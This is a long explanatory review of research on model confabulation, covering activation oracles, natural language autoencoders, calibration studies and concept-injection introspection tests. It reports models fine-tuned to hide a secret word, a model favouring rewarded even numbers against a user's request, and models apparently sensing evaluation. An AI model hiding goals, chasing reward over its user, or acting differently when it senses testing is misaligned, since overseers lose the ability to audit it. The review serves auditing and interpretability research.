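The mathematics about what maximises a test score is correct. But it explains how models behave only if developers train or select models for these scores, and if the habit of guessing carries over from exam questions to open-ended writing that nobody grades. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test whether changing the scoring produces a model that abstains when it should.

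### How a story reinforces itself

Each token a model writes has to fit the ones before it. If an entry opens by calling Liam's activity significant, the model is far more likely to write about why he matters than about cooking, whatever is happening inside the network. A small random difference in sampling early in the text can therefore determine what the rest is about.

EEG decoding shows how much earlier words can contribute to a decoder's output. Researchers tested many early decoders with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct previous words at every step. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) compared performance with and without this help. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, with teacher forcing, one decoder's output was closer in meaning to the right text than to any of 23 alternatives 68% of the time. Without it, the figure was 4.2%, the rate expected by chance. With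 teacher forcing, some decoders also did about as well on random noise as on real recordings, and *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) takes this as a sign that many of their words came from the language model's prior.

Memory extends the same effect across entries, because each of EMBER's prompts includes the five latest ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each stored entry about Liam doubles the odds of another. Starting from the 70% in the example, five such entries would raise the prior to 99%. Another story would then become more likely only if it fit the signal about 75 times better. Nobody has measured the real effect in EMBER.

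In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues tracked how inferences build up over eight rounds of conversation with two invented users. The number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 to 125. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest deleted only 0.4–5% of them from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user in the second round and kept it even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. But the prompt told the models to retain earlier attributes, so much of the growth came from following instructions. Two models replaced most of their memory between rounds despite the same prompt.

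False context can also make a model wrong without making it uncertain. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three models factual questions with no supporting passage, a correct passage, or one that another model had rewritten to contain plausible errors. They sampled 15 answers to each question. With the misleading passages, the models often got nearly all 15 wrong, even on questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and their token probabilities showed little uncertainty. An agent that reads its own earlier fabrications is in a similar position, although Zhou and colleagues did not feed the models their own answers.

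### When models hedge

Several of the studies found conditions under which models reliably admit to having too little evidence, whereas this account seems to predict that they never do.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline. The models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% with two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of market indicators.

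In a second experiment, Aggarwal replaced the numbers on the panel with values for the same asset on a different date. The models answered 36.8% of the time when every number was false and 37.6% when every number was real. With a sparser display, they answered 24.5% of the time. How often they answered seems to have depended on how the panel looked rather than on whether its numbers were true.

Two details make this less alarming. First, the averages combine models that behaved very differently. Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the effect, while three other models almost always answered and four never did (though one of those mostly produced unreadable output). Second, Aggarwal counted any probability as an answer, even 50%. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the 54.0% falls to 7.5%. Most of the answers were therefore hedged, though they still scored slightly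 worse than answering 50% every time would have. A journal entry doesn't include a probability, so a model that doesn't decline can hedge only in words.

Models behave very differently depending on what the prompt asks them to do first. When Aggarwal told the models to decide whether a question was knowable before acting, the answer rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent only reduced it to 47.6%. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to list what they could infer about a user. Only 0.7–4.6% of the inferences were wrong, even though the same models freely made unsupported claims when writing a dating profile or a recommendation letter.

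Models also decline to answer more readily when the problem is easy to see. They handled a coin toss almost perfectly when the question called it a fair coin, and they answered only 3.5% of the time when the market panel clearly belonged to a different asset. They answer more often when they are given more material that looks like evidence. In a test on cryptocurrency prices, seven models answered 0%, 5%, 32% and 50% of the time when the panel showed zero, two, four and seven indicators, respectively. Similarly, a long list of concepts with precise firing rates might lead EMBER's model to tell a more confident story than a short list would, even if all the rates were noise.

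A more capable model can be less cautious. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86.1% of the unknowable questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered none. It is also unsafe to choose a model based on its self-reported caution. In the study of invented user attributes, Qwen3 8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of the 12 models, while the independent judge flagged 49%, the highest. Across all 12, models that flagged fewer of their own claims tended to make more unsupported ones, but with so few models the true correlation could be zero.

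Developers can train a model to decline, but the model then also rejects some valid input. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that the version of Whisper that was best at staying silent on non-speech audio also deleted 58% of repeated speech. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that eliminated invented answers on blank images, although the model then refused some valid ones. The remaining invented answers came when the model was given the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. This failure is more relevant to EMBER, because noise from an idle spiking network reaches the language model as a list of familiar concepts with plausible numbers, not as a blank.

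## Models trained to put activations into words

EMBER's language model had never learned to read firing rates. Researchers have trained other models to read activations, and these should need to guess less because their training included which activations go with which words. Their descriptions carry information about the activations, but most of the specific claims in them can still be false.

The two main designs are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which write open-ended descriptions of one. NLA training rewards descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation.

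### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models, including Claude Haiku 3.5. An oracle starts as a copy of the target model, whose activations it will read. The target model first processes some text, and the researchers save its activations from one layer. They then write the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, a placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, the software adds the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

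h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it a length that the oracle's later layers can handle. The oracle therefore receives the direction of each activation but not its original length.

Training used about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the target model's system prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones the activations came from, which can be done with any text.

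In the most informative tests, the text doesn't contain the answer. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The team also taught several models facts about 100 invented people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy on the open models was about 5% without oracle training and 14% with it, while the oracle for Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These figures are low, but an oracle that only reconstructed its input text could have done no better than guessing.

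### When to believe an oracle

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, because the oracles were not trained to express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a better measure of confidence. They tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. Without the activations, an oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

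The simplest method is to ask the oracle how confident it is, from 0 to 100. One oracle, reading a model that was hiding the word "blue", reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Torrielli and colleagues also sampled 20 answers and used the share that agreed as the confidence. A third method calculated the probability the oracle assigned to each of the 20 candidate words and took the most probable, without having the oracle write freely.

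| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probabilities of listed candidates | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The confidence that the oracle wrote was useless by two measures, AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

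The list of candidates improved accuracy because nearly all the wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words. They gave something like "secret" or "password" instead, often copied from the question. In these cases, scoring the candidates found the right word a third to a half of the time, so the oracle had extracted more from the activations than its free-text answers showed. But this method always picks a word from the list, even if the right one isn't on it. An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding has to rely on free text.

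Agreement among samples works here because wrong guesses tend to differ from one another. An entropy test would therefore miss confabulated narration if the oracle gave the same wrong answer every time.

An oracle can also mislead by leaving out information that is present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word, and this made the oracles worse at naming it. In the clearest condition, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. A simple classifier could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle but not its answer. The effect was much smaller with models that had learned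 to refuse questions about their secret.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A question can also lead an oracle to confabulate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an oracle that invented a rationale about memorable brand names when asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks. The paper's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), developed at Anthropic, explain activations without being given a question.

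An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an activation in place of one token, and writes four or five short snippets describing the activation. The reconstructor receives only this text and predicts the original activation. It keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, and adds a simple final transformation.

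If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The team report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average activation would have an FVE of 0. Perfect reconstruction would give 1.

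A fresh copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never seen one there. The team therefore cut off ordinary texts at random points, saved the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text. They asked Claude for the features a language model would use to predict the next token, including what it must be "thinking about". Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries were guesses based on the text. The team then trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This starting phase typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

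The next phase is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each back into a vector, and training makes the descriptions that give the most accurate vectors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty discourages large departures from the style the verbalizer learned in the starting phase. After this training, the NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

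The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. In early runs without the starting phase, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while FVE kept rising. But the finished NLAs don't seem to rely on a private code, since paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly.

### The case for real content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the gains mainly show that the descriptions retain more of the text's information.

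Changing the model's activations gives stronger evidence. The team asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. When the added vector was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

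The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may only have made that word more likely, regardless of the model's plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers would be rewarded, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting vector at a single token made odd answers much more common. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

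The team take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice but think "belief" is too strong a word. In their view, the edit put the idea of a penalty into the vector, and adding that vector may have had much the same effect as telling the model in its prompt that even numbers would reduce its reward.

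Descriptions have also led to discoveries that the team could check against other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model started its answer, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for, and find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

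The secret-word models are a cleaner test because the experimenter knows the answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve models fine-tuned to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. The verbalizers had trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned the secret words during training. By contrast, in one of Anthropic's auditing tests, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation and might already have contained the information it was meant to find.

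A verbalizer could still work out "moon" from the hints the model was writing. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, which should remove much of what the text contributes. Descriptions of the difference still revealed the secret word for most of the models.

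### How much of a description is true

Individual sentences in these descriptions are still unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into claims and check them against the input text. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a text about Korean historical records but named a source the text didn't mention.

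Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though one might expect it to fall if false claims contribute less to the reward.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found worse results for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text, and these claims took up more than half of each description on average. Given a text stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, a verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified that the sentence was about somebody's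 real name but gave three different names, all wrong.

The same descriptions were informative in other ways. A judge that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

Lek and colleagues then trained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. The correlation between FVE and their confabulation index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index gives equal weight to writing defects, so it doesn't measure only false claims. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, and the team leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more confabulation.

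### Starting from false statements

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this more directly by changing the summaries used in the starting phase. The experimenters trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way. For another, they told Claude to write summaries containing only false statements loosely related to the text. For example, given an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

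The NLA that started on false statements had an FVE of 0.33 after the starting phase, compared with 0.61 for the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap, bringing them to 0.68 and 0.70 respectively. But 99.3% of the claims by the NLA that started on false statements were still implausible, meaning that they didn't fit the text. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

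Training did remove useless text. The experimenters ended every starting summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to write this sentence, but reinforcement learning eliminated it in fewer than 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation wastes space, but a false sentence can still help the reconstructor if it varies with the activation in a regular way.

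The verbalizer with the false start may have done well largely because of the few true things it wrote. Even when Claude invented everything else, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the normal summaries, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Whatever the reason, the verbalizer's FVE gave almost no sign that the rest of what it wrote was false. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the numbers may differ for larger systems.

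### Why the error rates differ

The three sets of results are not directly comparable. Anthropic's detailed figures are for Opus 4.6, while the other experiments used open models, most of them small. Anthropic used Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Lek and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the experiment with false summaries used Claude Opus 4.8.

The two studies also used different scoring rules. Lek and colleagues counted a claim against the description if the text didn't support it, even if nothing contradicted it. The judge in the false-summary experiment gave partial credit, skipped claims it couldn't assess, and gave nonsense a zero. Two of the figures for Qwen are almost identical, with 92.6% of claims unsupported or contradicted in one study and 92.4% implausible in the other. This is probably a coincidence, because the judge that gave the released Qwen NLA 92.6% gave Lek and colleagues'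 own retrained version 83.7%.

These differences may also explain why the rate of false claims stayed flat in Anthropic's study but rose in the others. None of the studies scored the Claude and open-model NLAs with the same judge, so it is hard to say whether larger models really do better.

More importantly, all three compared the descriptions with the text, which is only a stand-in for the activation. If a model is hiding the word "moon" and the verbalizer correctly reports it, a judge would mark the word as an error because nothing in the text supports it. So the rates count some correct readings as errors. They also leave out the claims that are the main reason to build a verbalizer, those about what the model is thinking, because these can't be checked against the text.

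Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim indirectly. Some NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated, although it hadn't written that it did. These descriptions were more common on tests than in real use, and became less common when the team made the tests more realistic. They also became more or less common when the team steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would have produced the same results. The experiments show that the descriptions track something related to testing, but they don't show that it is a belief.

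### What the reward misses

Lek and colleagues use a small example to show that a correct description can earn nothing under the usual reward. Suppose an activation always has a length of 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. With no description, the reconstructor might guess that it points right. The squared error is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if left, and 2 if up or down, for an average of 2.

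Now suppose the description is "horizontal", which rules out up and down. The same guess has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2. In general, the lowest average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations compatible with the description. Right and left cancel out, just as all four directions do, so μ is zero in both cases. The description has halved the possibilities, but the verbalizer gets no credit for it.

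Flow-NLA, the team's alternative, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. In their example, the activation points right, at (1, 0), but noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to up as to right. Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to 0.008. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels, because an almost clean copy makes the description unnecessary and an almost completely noisy one brings back the original problem. In this example, the correct description gets about one bit more reward than an uninformative one, which is the information gained by narrowing four possible directions to two.

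The table gives the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted, all scored by the same judge.

| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the retrained NLAs' for classifying the source text, but slightly less useful for predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus. Flow-NLA is an improvement, but most of its claims were still unsupported. The example with four directions explains why a verbalizer might leave out something true, but not why it adds something false. Flow-NLA never checks a description against the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording.

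### What good reconstruction shows

A description can be good enough to identify an activation without being true of it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by running rival descriptions through the reconstructor and checking which reconstruction was closer to the real activation. The verbalizer's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent copies of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%, chance 50%).

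Replacing a single word with a false one, such as "trademark" with "copyright", increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees. The error is normally about 22 degrees, so a single false word makes practically no difference.

The 60.2% figure comes from only 35 conversations and assumes that the verbalizer's original description was true. Lek and colleagues' results for the released Qwen NLA suggest that many of the original claims were also false, so some comparisons were probably between two false descriptions, which would pull the result towards chance. The tiny change in reconstruction error doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is better evidence that the reconstructor is almost insensitive to individual claims.

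Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information for its trained partner to pick out the activation. This rules out confabulation in which the model writes the same text whatever the signal. It doesn't show that the reconstructor interprets the words as a human reader would. If a verbalizer wrote "Portugal" whenever a text was about Latin America, the reconstructor could learn the substitution and the error would be just as low. An FVE of 0.7 also doesn't mean that a claim has a 70% chance of being true. FVE measures how close the reconstructed activation is to the original, and one correct word may account for most of a description's score.

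Evidence for a particular claim has to come from outside the pair of models. The rabbit experiment, the faulty training data and the secret words all provide such evidence, because each could have shown the description was wrong.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A description can also be accurate and still reveal nothing about what a network has learned. This problem arose with sparse autoencoders, an older method that breaks activations into features that are each active on only a few tokens. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and labels the feature. To score the label, a language model uses the label to judge which tokens activate the feature.

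Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with randomized weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained network. The difference was larger for small models.

The scoring method itself worked. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, the label scores fell to near chance. A network with random weights still receives real text, and the same word produces a similar pattern each time. A feature can therefore respond to one particular word, and a label naming that word will be correct. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in the trained network they became less tied to single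 tokens in later layers.

The labels described the text accurately, but they did not show that the network had learned the concepts they named. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same pipeline on a randomised network and counting a score as evidence of learning only if the trained network does better.

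## What models can report about their own states

Unlike activation verbalizers, most models that write about their own states have not been trained to do so. When EMBER's agent wrote that Liam's activity "feels significant", the sentence was partly about the neurons and partly about the language model, whose state nobody measured.

A model's report on its own state can draw on three separate abilities: detecting that something unusual is happening inside it, identifying what that is, and explaining how it affected the model's behaviour. Suppose an experimenter secretly adds the concept of bread to a model's activations, and the model starts writing about baking. The model might detect a change but identify it as apples. Or it might correctly identify bread, then make up a reason for mentioning baking. Some current models can detect such changes part of the time, but they identify them correctly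 much less often. They sometimes make up their explanations, although models can describe certain preferences they acquired in training.

### Planting a concept

The bread example is a case of concept injection, the method that Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used to test Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", for example, and subtracted the average activations for other words. If h is the activation at some layer, v the concept vector and α the chosen strength, the software replaces h with

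h′ = h + αv

The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked the model whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before naming the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because the injected vector also makes the model more likely to write the concept's name, and a model that had already written "bread" could work out the answer by reading its own text.

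At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 random words. Without an injection, the models Anthropic had released to the public made no false claims of detection in 100 trials. When Lindsey injected the vectors during unrelated questions that the models normally answered with "no", they did not say "yes" more often. In another variant, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still claimed detection 18% of the time, so it was probably not claiming to detect a thought just as an excuse to mention the word.

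Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when they were much longer than concept vectors, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. In these trials and in trials with reversed concept vectors, it named thoughts such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these names, although it may have genuinely detected the vectors.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and this influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as a state, for example by having something like a thought about love and not merely an impulse to write "love". The causal condition separates a report from a confabulation. Concept injection tests this condition directly, but the evidence for the last condition is only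 indirect.

### Why so many answers were "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) repeated the test on two very large open models, using 821 concepts. The rates below exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often produce.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
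| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

There were few runs without injection, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. The models still detected injections far more often than that at the best layers.

Qwen gave 4,733 wrong names, and 3,542 of them were "apple", which was not among the 821 concepts. "Dog" was a distant second. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong names were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, and Llama's showed the same pattern. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot tell what. If the models could identify the content, one would expect near misses, such as "wheat" for "bread".

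The grading weakens this last point. The grader, another language model, had instructions to accept any word related to the injected concept, so it would have counted "wheat" as correct. Wrong names were therefore unrelated to the concepts partly by definition. But this leniency also inflated the rate of correct naming, which was still low.

"Apple" looks like an extreme case of the prior determining the answer when the signal doesn't. Asked to "Name a word" without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. The prior can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's probability falls to 2.4% for "Pick a random word", and Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% for "Name a word" yet still chose it more often than any other wrong name.

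Three further experiments tried to separate detecting an injected concept from naming it. The model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok" before the question about injected thoughts. In the first experiment, Lederman and Mahowald primed the model by replacing this reply with the concept's name, such as "Bread." Qwen's largest gain in correct naming at any layer was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. In both models, naming gained more than detection at every layer. The obvious interpretation is that a model that has detected something guesses what it is from the conversation, where "bread" is a likely answer. Neither model claimed to detect a thought when the word appeared without an injection.

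They then stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Some of its earlier success at naming must therefore have come from the vector pushing the word into the answer. In layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early made no significant difference to naming. These include the layers where Qwen's claims of detection are most credible, so detection and naming are less separate than they first appear.

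The timing of the answers also supports this. Qwen often answered "yes" with its first token, and wrong names followed about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came later, perhaps because the injection needed time to overcome the model's tendency to say "apple".

Together, the results suggest that a real signal triggers the "yes" and that the model then fills in the most likely content. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

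### Models that say yes to absurd questions

An injection might also simply make a model more likely to agree. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this on plain questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" Qwen normally answers "no" to this question, but it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time under injection.

The results changed when they gave absurd questions the same introduction as the real test, including the statement that half the trials would be controls. At one layer and injection strength, Qwen said 29% of the time that it had hands it could feel. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, which it never did without an injection. In the same layers, it claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it agreed with either absurd statement. Agreement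 with a strange premise therefore probably explains part of the detection rate, but not all of it.

It is less clear that the remainder concerns the model itself. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and asked whether a different model in a transcript had received an injection. Qwen had no basis for an answer, but for injections at many layers it answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. For injections in the early layers, it answered "yes" much less often about the other model, and an earlier version of the paper took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, the rate of "yes" answers for early layers was low too, and they lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

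Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass the test by detecting any irregularity, whether internal or in its prompt. They added trials without an injection, where the prompt instead told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials. Even when given the option to attribute the irregularity to the prompt, the models couldn't tell the two cases apart.

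This is a serious problem for any claim that models monitor their own activations, though it may not apply equally to every model. The unexplained "Bread." in the priming experiment was also odd text, and it produced no false alarms. But it was milder than an instruction to be obsessed, and the models in that experiment were larger, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Small models need more careful testing. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B has a general bias towards "yes", which confounds the usual yes-or-no question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead asks a model which of ten tokens received the injection. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters beat the 10% expected by chance. They did worse than chance with random vectors of the same length, so they were not just responding to the size of the injection.

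### Does detection depend on the concept?

Calling the signal "content-agnostic" may be too strong. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. By default, a small set of features they call gates pushes the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, some of them specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Detection rates also range from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments".

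What the experimenter injects therefore affects whether the model notices, but the model's answer about noticing doesn't necessarily contain information about what was injected. Macar and colleagues agree that noticing and naming are largely separate. When they returned the gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming, they started the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought. Under the same change to the gates, the rate of correct names fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

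Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide other evidence for access to content. They injected a concept early in a conversation and then stopped the injection. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the model's stored computations still contained information that distinguished the concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave such a trace, and make the right word more likely, without the model recognising anything as an injected thought. This is a fair reply, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because they can attribute any correct name to the injection's lasting effect on the word's probability.

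The low detection rates can be raised. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added to every run, raised the rate at which the model noticed and correctly named new concepts by about 55 percentage points, without false alarms. They think the vector brings out an ability the model already had. But the training examples showed the model exactly how to answer, so the result is weaker evidence about what models report without help.

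The role the model plays also affects whether it confabulates. Gemma made no false claims when it answered as the usual assistant, but it confabulated when the prompt presented the exchange as a dialogue between named characters or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. EMBER's prompt also gives the model a character to play.

### Relief from a tool that does nothing

Concept injection changes a model's state without changing the prompt. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, did roughly the opposite, keeping a task the same but changing the wording around it. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. Nobody told the models that success was impossible. With every action, they had to describe their state in a few words and rate its aversiveness from 1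 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

The models had a second tool, `reset_state`. Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain" and said it would restore a neutral state. It only returned a message that the system was back to baseline. In control runs, a tool called `check_status` reported that all services were running normally.

Across 283 uses of the relief tool, the rating fell by an average of 1.17 points between each use and the next action (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39). In one case, Opus went from "frustrated" at 5 to "cautiously optimistic" at 3. None of the study's 200 runs succeeded at the task.

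| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief description only | Relief message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 |

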